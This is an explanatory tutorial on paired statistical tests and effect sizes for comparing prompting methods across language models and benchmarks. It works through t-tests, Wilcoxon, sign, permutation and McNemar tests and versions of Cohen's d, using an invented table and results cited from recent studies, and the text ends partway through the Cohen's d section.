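# Paired statistical tests and effect sizes for comparing prompting methods across many models and tasks

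## The table of scores and the question a test is meant to answer

A language model is a program that replies to text with text, and the text it receives is called the prompt. A prompting method is a procedure for writing prompts that can be applied to any question, such as adding the sentence "Let me think step by step" or pasting the question in twice. Small changes to a prompt can alter how often a model answers correctly, so researchers test a prompting method against a plain prompt on several models and several benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with known answers. They record the scores in a table, and many then summarize the table with two numbers. A paired t-test measures how easily chance alone could have produced the average gain, and Cohen's d measures the size of the gain relative to the spread of the scores. Both results are hard to interpret without knowing what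 "chance" covers, which depends on how the table was produced and what the researcher wants to conclude from it.

A prompting method as applied in an experiment is a condition. The baseline is the condition that the others have to beat, usually the barest prompt that still yields an answer. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, took the plain question as their baseline and the same question twice in a row as their method. (A model reads from left to right, so the words early in a question cannot take account of the later ones; in the second copy they can.)

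The meaning of a difference in scores depends on the baseline. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, compared long professional profiles, such as a manual for "an experienced bioinformatician", with the one-line prompt "You are a helpful assistant." A gain over that line could come from the profile's expertise or from its length, so Kassis also tried profiles from unrelated professions. Leviathan and colleagues also controlled for length by padding the plain question with full stops until it was as long as the doubled one, and found that the padding did not help.

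### Runs, questions, tasks and models

*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compares eight conditions, a baseline and seven prompting methods, on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and eight models that were not otherwise asked to reason. Each benchmark is a task, and each combination of a model and a task is a cell. The resulting table has 80 cells, each with one score per condition, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly. The paper compares conditions only on cells where all eight were run, since averages depend on which cells are included. The baseline averaged 48.27% on those 80 cells but 60.79% on all 244 cells where it was run, because the larger set included stronger models.

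Each score in such a table summarizes results at several levels, starting with the single answer. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can get a question right once and wrong the next time. A run is one complete pass of a model over a set of questions, and results differ between runs. Kassis gave one model the same 280 science questions three times under both conditions, and the profile's advantage over the baseline was 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 percentage points. On 60 harder bioinformatics problems the three differences were −11.7, −18.3 and 0.0, so a researcher who had made only the third run would have reported a tie.

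*Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes each question as having its own probability of a correct answer from a given model, so that a single answer is like one toss of a weighted coin. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the same idea as

s<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

where s<sub>i</sub> is the score on question i, x<sub>i</sub> is the average the model would reach on that question over endless repeats, and ε<sub>i</sub> is the luck of the particular answer. In Miller's worked case the questions range evenly from hopeless to certain. Luck then accounts for two-thirds of the variance (a measure of scatter) in single-answer scores, and differences between questions for the other third.

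Preet and colleagues turned the model's randomness down to zero, which hides this layer but doesn't necessarily make the score more precise. The model may then always get a question right that it would otherwise get right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it would otherwise get right 40% of the time. Miller shows that this can triple the variance between questions.

Each run repeats the same questions. Each question is nested within one task, so a question about contract law belongs only to the law benchmark. Tasks and models are crossed, meaning every model attempts every task. The prompting conditions are crossed with all of these, and the comparison is "paired" because each model answers each question under both conditions.

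### An invented table

The following table uses invented data for four models and five tasks. Each entry is a cell difference, the score under the new condition minus the baseline score for the same model and task, in percentage points. A model that rises from 61% to 70% on a task has a cell difference of 9.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 9 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
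| Logic | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Medicine | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Law | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trivia | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The mean of all 20 cell differences, the grand mean, is 2.6 points, but few of the differences are close to it. The gains range from 8 to 11 points in arithmetic and from 2 to 6 in logic, and all other differences are within two points of zero. Real results can follow this pattern. Preet and colleagues cite an earlier review of published results in which step-by-step prompting helped mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

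### The vocabulary of chance

The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers scatters around its mean. It is calculated by squaring each number's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing the sum by one less than the count of numbers, and taking the square root. For the 20 cell differences, it is about 3.9 points, which is larger than the grand mean.

The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation that the mean would show if someone repeated the whole study many times with fresh draws. For n independent draws, it equals the standard deviation of the individual draws divided by √n, so halving it takes four times as many draws. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports that a small open model answered 29.1% of 1,497 multiple-choice questions correctly, with a standard error of 1.17 points.

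A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 26.8% to 31.4%. If the assumptions behind the standard error hold, intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies.

The null hypothesis is that there is no real difference, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 how often the word "mango" appeared in lists of ten fruits. It was right in 445 of 500 trials with one wording of the request and in 483 of 500 with another. If the two wordings worked equally well, a gap at least that large would turn up about six times in a million, so Ball and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis, as researchers conventionally do when p falls below 0.05. A p-value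 is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure how large or useful a difference is.

All of these definitions rest on imagined repetitions of the study, and the analyst has to decide what changes between them. For the first wording, 89.0% correct in 500 trials gives a margin of error of about 2.7 points if only the lists change. Rewording the request moved the score by 7.6 points, but the margin doesn't include this kind of variation because it was calculated for a fixed wording.

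### Three questions about one table

Psychologists faced the same problem half a century ago. Ball and colleagues retell a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark discussed in 1973. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds nouns significantly easier. Another picks different words and finds verbs significantly easier. Each result may hold for the words tested, but both general conclusions are false. The experimenters had allowed for chance in the choice of people but not in the choice of words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) renews the warning for tests of language models, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) extends it to single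 answers that researchers treat as typical of a prompt.

A factor is fixed if its levels are the only ones of interest, and random if they stand in for a larger population. Readers could ask any of three questions about the invented table, and the questions differ in which factors are random.

| Question | What a repetition would draw afresh | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Did the method help on these questions with these models? | The sampled answers | Questions, tasks, models |
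| Would it help these models on new tasks? | Answers, questions, tasks | Models |
| Would it help new models on new tasks? | Answers, questions, tasks, models | Only the two conditions |

If the conclusion is only about **these questions and these models**, the only uncertainty comes from random variation in the models' answers, and enough repeated runs would remove it. Such a conclusion suits a company that will use exactly these models on exactly this work. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, calls the corresponding quantity for a single model "benchmark accuracy". It distinguishes this from "generalized accuracy", the expected score on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because they also include the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. Two models can therefore differ significantly in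 benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A result that holds for new questions of the same kind may not hold for new tasks. Averaged over nine text benchmarks, Kassis's profiles scored 0.6 points below the baseline, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. Kassis labels the interval "across fixed tasks" because the calculation resampled questions within each benchmark but kept the same nine benchmarks. The interval therefore doesn't show how the profiles would score on a tenth benchmark.

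If the question is about **these models on new tasks**, the five tasks are a sample, and the grand mean can depend heavily on which tasks are included. In the invented table, removing arithmetic lowers it from 2.6 to 1.0, while removing trivia raises it to 3.5. Another researcher could have made an equally reasonable choice of benchmarks and arrived at either figure.

More questions per task would not help much either, since they would only make the estimates for these five tasks more precise. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit when ranking models that work through scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools). Where few scaffolds were available, even infinitely many similar problems would have raised the reliability of the ranking by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

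A method's record on some tasks can be a poor guide to its performance on others. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), step-by-step prompting lowered the scores of 95 models on clinical text. The average loss was 5.8 points in the strongest fifth of the models and 9.9 in the weakest fifth. Results from arithmetic benchmarks alone would have given little reason to expect these losses.

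**New models, new tasks.** Most general claims of the form "this method improves language models" are about new models as well as new tasks, so they treat both the models and the tasks as samples. The models in the invented table give similar results, since dropping any one of them leaves the grand mean between 2.3 and 2.8. But these four may be more like one another than like next year's models. Preet and colleagues found that "Let me think step by step" added 4.41 points on their eight models. It made no measurable difference on the same ten benchmarks for four other models that reason before answering without being told to.

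In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how training changes a model's response to prompts that assign it a persona, such as a person with a high tolerance for risk. They tested generalisation to new questions separately from generalisation to new models. For one model family, patterns learned on some questions improved predictions on new questions by 3.1 points, where a point is one per cent of the total squared size of the effects. Patterns from six other pairs of models improved predictions by only 0.19 points on average, even after adjustment to the new model. An effect can therefore be predictable within one model but of little use for predicting the effect in another.

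Results for prompt repetition have differed between experiments that used different tasks and models. Leviathan and colleagues counted 47 significant wins and no losses in 70 combinations of model and benchmark. Preet and colleagues found that the method scored above the baseline in 30 of their 80 cells and below it in 45. The two experiments shared two benchmarks but no models. Differences in how the teams wrote the repeated prompt may also have contributed, so the conflict cannot be attributed to the models or the tasks alone.

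Whether to treat models as a sample is a matter of judgement. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats questions and prompt wordings as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually pick models deliberately and do not aim to generalise to a population of them. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, bases the choice on the claim being made. In simulated data where three models graded learners' writing, the reliability of the grades was .98 as a measure of those three models' judgements and .93 as a measure of any capable model's judgements. Kishore accepts the .98 only for claims about those three models. That rule seems right for prompting methods, and under it a paper that recommends a method for models in general cannot treat the few models it tested as fixed.

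### What counts as one observation

Which of these questions a test is meant to answer also affects the unit of analysis, which is what counts as one observation and so determines the n in the standard error. Preet and colleagues could have used about 4,300 questions, 80 cells, ten tasks or eight models, and they used the cells. Leviathan and colleagues used single questions and ran a separate test in each of their 70 combinations. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses models as the unit for the effect of step-by-step prompting and single questions for the effect of altering the questions.

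Questions are the natural unit for a claim about more questions of the same sort. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends pairing by question because the inference then rests on many independent items rather than on the few models tested. For a claim about new tasks, the sample is the five tasks in the invented table, and for a claim about new models, it is the four models. The table's 20 cells do not give a sample size of 20, because they come from the same five tasks and four models and so are not independent.

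## The paired t-test on model-task scores and its alternatives

Researchers often run a paired t-test on the cells all the same, counting each cell difference as one independent observation. The calculation has six steps:

1. In each cell, subtract the baseline score from the score under the new condition. This gives n differences.
2. Average the differences to get their mean, d̄.
3. Calculate their standard deviation, s.
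4. Divide s by √n to get the standard error of the mean.
5. Divide the mean by its standard error: t = d̄ / (s/√n).
6. Compare t with the t-distribution for n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value.

The degrees of freedom are the number of differences that could still vary once the mean is known, which is n − 1. The t-distribution is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has thicker tails, because s is an estimate and can be far from the true value when n is small.

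In the invented table, the mean difference is 2.6 points. The squared distances from the mean add up to 282.8, and dividing by 19 and taking the square root gives s = 3.86. The standard error is 3.86/√20 = 0.863, so t(19) = 2.6/0.863 = 3.01. The two-sided p-value is about 0.007, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 4.4 points. Dependence among the cells would probably make the true p-value larger.

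A large t can come from a large mean difference, from consistent differences or from many cells. Eighty cells with the same mean and standard deviation would give t = 6.0, although the average improvement would be no larger. Some papers report an F from a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which can compare more than two conditions. With two conditions, as Mandujano Reyes notes, F is the square of t (here 9.1) and leads to the same decision.

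### What pairing gains

A researcher could also average the 20 scores under each condition and compare the two averages as if they came from unrelated experiments. The difference would still be 2.6 points, but its standard error would usually be much larger. For scores A and B under the two conditions, the variance of the mean difference is

Var(d̄) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and the unpaired comparison leaves it out. In a table of benchmark scores, it is usually large and positive because stronger models and easier tasks produce higher scores under both prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the unpaired calculation as counting the variation between easy and hard tasks twice.

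If the two conditions have equal variances and their scores have a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 halves it, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. (Miller reports a cut of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives one half.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the variance can fall to zero at a correlation of 1, in which case every cell would show the same gain. Pairing would increase the variance only if the correlation were negative, meaning that cells with high baseline scores tended to have low scores under the new prompt.

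The results of Preet and colleagues show how much pairing can matter. Their best method averaged 52.96% over 80 cells, with a 95% margin of error of 4.57 points, and the baseline averaged 48.27%, with a margin of 4.22, so the two intervals overlap. If the averages are treated as independent, the difference of 4.69 points has a standard error of about 3.1 points and a p-value of about 0.13. The paired test on the same scores gave a p-value below one in a million, which implies a standard error under 0.9 points. Nearly all of the scatter in the two averages came from differences between models and tasks, and those differences have no bearing on which prompt is better.

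Pairing removes only the variation that the two conditions share. It doesn't show whether the gain would recur if the models ran again, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats as a separate question that needs repeated runs.

### ReasonLab, a large example

In a comparison published in July 2026, Preet and colleagues ran all eight conditions through one program to separate the effect of the prompting method from everything else that varies between papers. They used the same system prompts, one answer per question and one procedure for reading the answers. The ten datasets range from 30 competition mathematics problems to 779 questions about medical treatment, and most of the others have about 500 questions.

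Five of the seven methods tell the model to reason before it answers. CoT (chain of thought) adds "Let me think step by step." CoT-Expert adds the role of a reliability engineer, and CoT-Inductive asks for inductive reasoning. Plan-and-Solve asks the model to gather information and make a plan. Self-Analogical has it invent three similar problems and solve them first. The other two methods don't tell the model to reason first. Prompt-Repeat repeats the question, and Self-Generate has the model write a background document and then answer from it.

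The paper separates the eight models without built-in reasoning from the four that reason regardless of the prompt. With ten datasets, the first group has 80 model-dataset cells and the second has 40. Any reasoning in the first group has to come from the prompt, while in the second the prompt adds an instruction to models that already reason.

The table below shows the results for the 80 cells without built-in reasoning. Gains are in percentage points over the baseline, and the last column counts the cells where the method scored above, level with and below the baseline.

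| Method | Mean gain | Median gain | p, t-test | p, Wilcoxon | Wins/ties/losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Analogical | 4.69 | 4.42 | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 | 64/0/16 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 4.61 | 3.42 | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 | 60/3/17 |
| CoT | 4.41 | 3.52 | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 | 59/3/18 |
| CoT-Expert | 4.25 | 2.80 | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 | 55/4/21 |
| CoT-Inductive | 3.92 | 3.02 | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 | 56/3/21 |
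| Self-Generate | −1.09 | −1.80 | 0.075 | 0.006 | 26/2/52 |
| Prompt-Repeat | −1.15 | −0.40 | 0.017 | 0.021 | 30/5/45 |

For the 40 cells with built-in reasoning, the same tests gave:

| Method | Mean gain | Median gain | p, t-test | p, Wilcoxon | Wins/ties/losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.760 | 0.592 | 21/3/16 |
| CoT-Inductive | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.581 | 0.377 | 18/3/19 |
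| Self-Analogical | −0.37 | −0.60 | 0.466 | 0.219 | 16/1/23 |
| Prompt-Repeat | −0.39 | 0.00 | 0.290 | 0.407 | 16/6/18 |
| CoT-Expert | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.167 | 0.192 | 18/2/20 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.51 | 0.00 | 0.266 | 0.381 | 16/5/19 |
| Self-Generate | −2.95 | −2.80 | 0.00008 | 0.0001 | 8/3/29 |

All five instructions to reason raised scores in the first group, by 3.92 to 4.69 points, and the differences among the five were not significant. In the second group, no method beat the baseline on average. Six methods scored at most 0.51 points below it, and Self-Generate scored 2.95 points below it.

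For models that already reason, working back from p = 0.760 gives a 95% interval for the effect of CoT from about −1.1 to 0.8 points. If the 40 cells are independent observations, a gain like the 4.41 points in the first group is very unlikely. The high p-value alone would not establish that CoT has no effect on these models, because a large standard error can also produce a high p-value.

The last two rows of the first table show why it helps to report several tests side by side. Self-Generate and Prompt-Repeat lost almost the same amount on average, but the t-test gave p-values of 0.075 and 0.017 because their score differences had different spreads, with implied standard deviations of about 5.4 and 4.2 points. Self-Generate lost in twice as many cells as it won, and its median loss was larger than its mean loss, which suggests that a few large gains offset many moderate losses. Some of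 those gains may have come from the mathematics dataset, where Self-Generate scored best of all the methods and where a single question is worth 3.3 points. The Wilcoxon test, which gives less weight to extreme values, gave a p-value of 0.006 for Self-Generate.

The paper's text describes Prompt-Repeat's loss as non-significant under the t-test, but the table gives p = 0.017, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

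None of these tests can detect a mistake in how the scores were produced. Preet and colleagues asked models to give each answer as a JSON object, which is text in a fixed format that a program can read. Under Self-Analogical, the model writes one object for each of its three practice problems and another for the real question. More than 95% of its responses contained several objects, and in 72% the first differed from the last. The scoring program read the last one. If it had read the first, it would have graded the answer to a practice problem, and the method's average would have dropped from 52.96% to 22.50%. The same change moved the other methods by 0.10 points on average. One line of code could have turned the best method in the table into the worst by a wide margin, and that result would also have been highly significant in a t-test.

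### Three objections to the t-test

The standard case against this use of the t-test comes from Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). Researchers compared two classifiers, programs that learn to sort items into categories, on a collection of datasets, much as they now compare two prompts on a collection of benchmarks. Demšar read five years of papers from a leading machine learning conference and found no established procedure for these comparisons. He raised three objections to the paired t-test.

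His first objection is that differences on different datasets may not be commensurable (on the same scale). A rise from 40% to 45% on a graduate-level examination counts the same in the mean as a rise from 90% to 95% on school science, although the first removes a twelfth of the errors and the second removes half. If the two gains aren't comparable, neither their average nor a test of it has a clear meaning. One remedy is to divide each difference by the average of the two scores, but every rescaling requires its own assumptions. The objection is weaker when the tasks are closely related, such as several sets of medical questions.

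The second objection is that, with fewer than about 30 datasets, the t-test's p-value is accurate only if the differences are normally distributed, and benchmark differences may not be. The invented table, for example, has a cluster of values near zero and a tail of large gains. A researcher could test for normality first, but such tests rarely detect a departure in a small sample. Demšar called this ironic because the small samples that make normality necessary also make it impossible to check. Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, describes evaluation software that uses a normality test to help choose between the t-test and its alternatives. That is reasonable with thousands of questions, but Demšar's argument counts against doing it with ten tasks.

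Demšar's third objection is that a few extreme values can distort the result. Suppose Model C had gained 41 points in arithmetic instead of 11. The mean gain would rise from 2.6 to 4.1 points, but the standard deviation would rise from 3.9 to 9.3. As a result, t would fall to 1.97 and the p-value would rise to about 0.06, so a larger gain in one cell would have made the method's advantage non-significant. Gains this large do occur. Leviathan and colleagues built a task in which the model has to find the 25th name in a list of 50, and repeating the prompt raised one model's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%.

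Demšar also assumed that running two algorithms on several datasets gives "a sample of independent measurements". Each dataset supplied one difference, so his sample size was the number of datasets, which he expected to be well below 30. When a prompting study tests eight models, each dataset supplies eight differences, and his reasoning does not cover that case. By his count, the 80 cells of Preet and colleagues would give a sample size of ten, because they cover ten datasets.

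### Ranks, signs and permutations

Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks. The researcher ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs and starting with 1 for the smallest. Differences of equal size share the average of their ranks. The researcher then adds up the ranks of the positive differences and, separately, those of the negative ones. If neither condition is better, the two sums should be similar. A very small sum on one side is evidence of a difference between the conditions.

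Demšar worked through an example with 14 datasets. He compared two versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, one with a setting left at zero and the other with that setting tuned. The tuned version was better on ten datasets, worse on two and level on two. The largest difference, 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, got rank 14. A gain of 0.005 and a loss of 0.005 each got rank 3.5. The two zero differences each got rank 1.5, and he gave one to each side. The positive ranks added up to 93 and the negative ranks to 12. According to published tables, a result for 14 datasets is significant at the 0.05 level if the smaller of the two sums is 21 or less, so he rejected the null hypothesis.

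The same procedure on the invented table gives rank sums of 170.5 and 39.5. The smaller sum is below 52, the critical value for 20 differences, so this result is significant too, with a p-value of about 0.01. Changing Model C's gain from 11 to 41 points would not change the result, because that gain already has the highest rank.

The test still needs differences to be roughly comparable across tasks, since a five-point gain on one task has to count as larger than a three-point gain on another. It also works best with unrounded scores, because rounding creates ties, as it did in the invented table of whole numbers. Ties make a real difference harder to detect. The null hypothesis is that the differences are spread symmetrically around zero, so the test can reject it when the differences are very lopsided, even if their mean or median is zero.

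If the differences are normal, the t-test is slightly more likely than the Wilcoxon test to detect an effect. Demšar compared the two tests on results from real classifiers, drawing ten datasets at random from a collection of 40 and repeating this a thousand times. The Wilcoxon test gave lower p-values in almost all cases and rejected the null hypothesis more often. He concluded that real results commonly violate the t-test's assumptions. The experiment is suggestive but not conclusive, because he had no independent way of knowing when the null hypothesis should have been rejected.

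The sign test counts wins and compares the count with tosses of a fair coin. It ignores the sizes of the differences, so it doesn't assume that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another, but it loses a lot of information. In the invented table, the new condition wins 12 cells, loses 4 and ties 4. Splitting the ties evenly gives 14 wins out of 20 and p = 0.12, while dropping them gives 12 out of 16 and p = 0.08. Neither result is significant, although all the large differences are wins.

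The treatment of ties can determine whether a result is significant. Demšar counted 11 wins out of 14 in his example and called the result significant based on an approximate table, but the exact p-value is 0.057, just above the 0.05 threshold. Leaving out both ties gives 10 wins out of 12 and p = 0.039.

A permutation test also uses the mean difference but does not assume that the differences are normally distributed. If the two prompts are equivalent, the labels "new" and "baseline" are interchangeable within each cell, and swapping them reverses the sign of that cell's difference. The researcher tries every combination of swaps, or a large random sample of them as Mitra describes, and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. The 20 cells allow 1,048,576 combinations, and in 7,552 of them the mean is at least 2.6 points from zero. This gives p = 0.0072,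 almost the same as the t-test's p-value.

The two methods give different results when there is an outlier. With a gain of 41 points for Model C, the permutation p-value stays at 0.0072 while the t-test's rises to about 0.06. The permutation test works for any score that a program can recalculate after swapping labels, including scores with no standard formula for their error. But swapping labels independently in each cell again assumes that the cells are independent, so the test does not protect against dependence between them.

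### Right and wrong answers within one cell

A cell difference summarizes hundreds of answers, and a researcher may want to know whether the difference in one cell could be due to chance. Each question then gives a pair of results, right or wrong under each prompt. Let b be the number of questions the model answers correctly only under the new prompt, and c the number it answers correctly only under the baseline. With N questions, the gain is (b − c)/N.

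McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only b and c. If the prompts are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact version of the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For large counts, researchers can use the approximation

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

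and compare the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, where values above 3.84 are significant at the 0.05 level.

In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026), a prompt with 300 solved examples scored 71.5% on 200 questions of spatial and logical reasoning, and one with 100 examples scored 69.5%, a difference of four questions. The exact test gave p = 0.219. Only one split produces both that difference and that p-value, which is that the prompts disagreed on six questions, five in favour of the longer prompt and one against. Six coin tosses have 64 possible sequences, and 14 of them are at least as uneven as five to one, which gives 14/64 = 0.219. The 194 questions on which the prompts agreed do not affect the p-value.

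Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used McNemar's test to check whether compressing a model to save memory had made it less accurate. In a typical case, the original model is right about half the time and the compressed version's results differ from it on a tenth of the questions, so ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. One kind of compression lowered the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter model by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, against about 0.44 for unrelated samples, and the p-value was 0.00002. The test was one-sided and checked only for losses, which roughly halves the p-value compared with a test for a change in either direction.

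Some disagreement occurs even when nothing has changed. Kübler and colleagues reran the same model with the same command and randomness set to zero, and 1.3% of the results still flipped between right and wrong because of small rounding errors. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, and the test found no difference. A count of changed answers would therefore be a poor measure of whether a prompt helps, which depends on the balance between b and c.

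McNemar's test applies only to scores with two values, so papers usually use it for those and a paired t-test for other scores. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a language model for Yiddish, uses the exact McNemar test for whether the model found the correct dictionary form of a word, and a paired t-test for translation scores, which can take any value between two limits. With a few hundred questions or more, a t-test on differences of −1, 0 and 1 gives almost the same p-value as McNemar's. Kübler and colleagues found that a permutation test did as well, and they recommend it for scores with more than two values, since converting those to right and wrong loses information.

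Kübler and colleagues compared three ways of extending the test from one cell to a whole table. The first pools the tasks by summing b and c across them. The second takes the task with the strongest evidence of a loss and calculates how often chance would produce evidence that strong somewhere in the table. The third, Fisher's method, combines the tasks' separate p-values. For one lightly compressed model, which had lost 0.11 points overall, the p-values were 0.21, 0.014 and 0.013, respectively. Pooling diluted a loss that was concentrated in part of the table. All three methods test the null hypothesis that nothing changed on any of the tasks, so rejecting it establishes a change on at least one of them, but not that the change would appear on other tasks.

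Leviathan and colleagues tested each of their 70 model-task combinations separately and counted a win wherever McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.1. If repetition did nothing, that threshold would produce about seven false results at most, split between wins and losses, so their 47 wins and no losses can't plausibly be luck. But this count leaves out the results from the other 23 combinations. Demšar objected to counting only significant wins by imagining an algorithm that beats another on all of a thousand datasets, but never by a significant margin. The count of significant wins would be zero, despite overwhelming evidence of a difference.

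### Choosing a test

The tests evaluate different hypotheses, so they can lead to different conclusions about the same table. The last column gives the p-value for the 20 cells of the invented table.

| Test | Question it answers | Suits | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Is the mean difference zero? | Comparable gains, no extreme values, or many independent pairs | 0.007 |
| Permutation test | Would random swaps of the labels often give a mean this large? | Unusual distributions and custom scores | 0.007 |
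| Wilcoxon test | Are the differences balanced around zero when ranked by size? | Few pairs, outliers, gains that are only roughly comparable | about 0.01 |
| Sign test | Does one condition win more often than the other? | Gains whose sizes cannot be compared | 0.12 |
| McNemar's test | When only one condition gets a question right, is it usually the same one? | Right or wrong answers within one cell | needs single answers |

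A company that wants to know how many more correct answers a prompt will give across a fixed mix of work needs the mean gain, outliers included, and should use the t-test or the permutation test. Someone who wants a prompt that rarely does harm might care more about the number of wins. For a general comparison over a modest number of tasks, Demšar's preference for the Wilcoxon test seems sound, as long as the paper also reports the mean gain. Researchers should choose the test before they see the p-values, because being free to choose among results of 0.007, 0.01 and 0.12 would raise the false positive rate above the 5% that a threshold of 0.05 is meant to allow.

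### The choice of unit in two recent studies

The choice of test often matters less than the choice of what to pair. Two papers from autumn 2026 compare prompting methods using suitable paired tests, but they support quite different kinds of conclusions.

In October, Krazius and colleagues paired results by question. They tested one model, GPT-4o-mini, on 200 questions from each of six datasets under ten conditions: a plain prompt, and three sizes each of prompts with fixed examples, prompts with examples retrieved to match the question, and prompts the model had revised. On the five datasets with a single best condition, they used McNemar's test to compare it with the runner-up, or with both runners-up where two tied. On the sixth, three conditions tied for first and they ran no test. Two of the eight comparisons gave a p-value of 0.219 and six gave 1.000. After correction for multiple testing,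 all eight were 1.000. They concluded that no technique was consistently superior.

None of those eight tests could have been significant, because the largest lead was two points, or four questions out of 200. Even a lead of five questions gives p = 0.0625 when the two conditions disagree on only those five, so significance requires a lead of at least six questions, or three points. The paper did not test the larger gaps between the new methods and the plain prompt. On elementary mathematics, retrieved examples scored 66.0% and the plain prompt 54.5%. That gap of 23 questions would be significant, before any correction, unless the two conditions disagreed on more than about 125 of the 200 questions. The results are therefore compatible with some of these methods being much better than a plain prompt for this model on this kind of question.

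*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, from November, paired scores by model to test step-by-step prompting. Each of the 16 models had one average reasoning score and one average knowledge score under each condition, so a Wilcoxon test had 16 pairs, regardless of how many thousands of questions went into the averages. Reasoning scores rose for 14 models, with a median gain of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.008. Knowledge scores rose for 9, with a median gain of 0.001 and p = 0.597. A sign test on 14 wins out of 16 would have given p = 0.004. The Wilcoxon p-value is higher because that test also accounts for the size of the two losses.

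The same paper switched to pairing results by question when it studied the effect of replacing the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above". It ran a separate McNemar test for each of 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Accuracy fell significantly in all 24, by a median of 0.346. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had a significant effect in only 3 of 24.

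Krazius and colleagues paired by question, so they could draw conclusions about further questions for GPT-4o-mini, but the ten conditions might have ranked differently on another model. Pairing by model gives evidence about whether step-by-step prompting helps similar models, on average over a fixed set of benchmarks. But several of the 16 models belong to the same families, and different benchmarks could have changed all 16 averages at once.

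## Cohen's d and the choice of standard deviation

A p-value depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the gain, so many papers also report Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. The division removes the unit of measurement, which helps when the unit means little to readers. For example, a ten-point difference on an attitude questionnaire is small if the standard deviation of people's scores is 100 points and very large if it is 5.

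Researchers can compute more than one standard deviation from paired scores, and d can change severalfold depending on which one they divide by. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, points out that researchers call all of the results "Cohen's d" and recommends subscripts to tell them apart.

### Versions of d and how they are related

The original version compares two separate groups, such as patients who took a drug and patients who did not:

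d_s = (M₁ − M₂) / s_pooled

s_pooled = √( [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

Here M₁ and M₂ are the group means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations within the groups, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of observations. If the groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances.

Paired scores allow two other calculations:

d_z = d̄ / s_diff

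d_av = d̄ / [(s₁ + s₂)/2]

Both d_z and d_av are calculated by dividing the mean difference, d̄, by a standard deviation. For d_z, this is the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much the gain varies from pair to pair. For d_av, it is the average of the standard deviations of the raw scores under the two conditions.

In the invented table, the mean difference is 2.6 points and the cell differences have a standard deviation of 3.86, so d_z = 2.6/3.86 = 0.67. The table doesn't include the raw scores, but suppose they have a standard deviation of 15 points under each condition. Then d_av = 2.6/15 = 0.17. By the usual labels, 0.67 is a medium effect and 0.17 falls below the cutoff for a small one, although both describe the same gain of 2.6 points.

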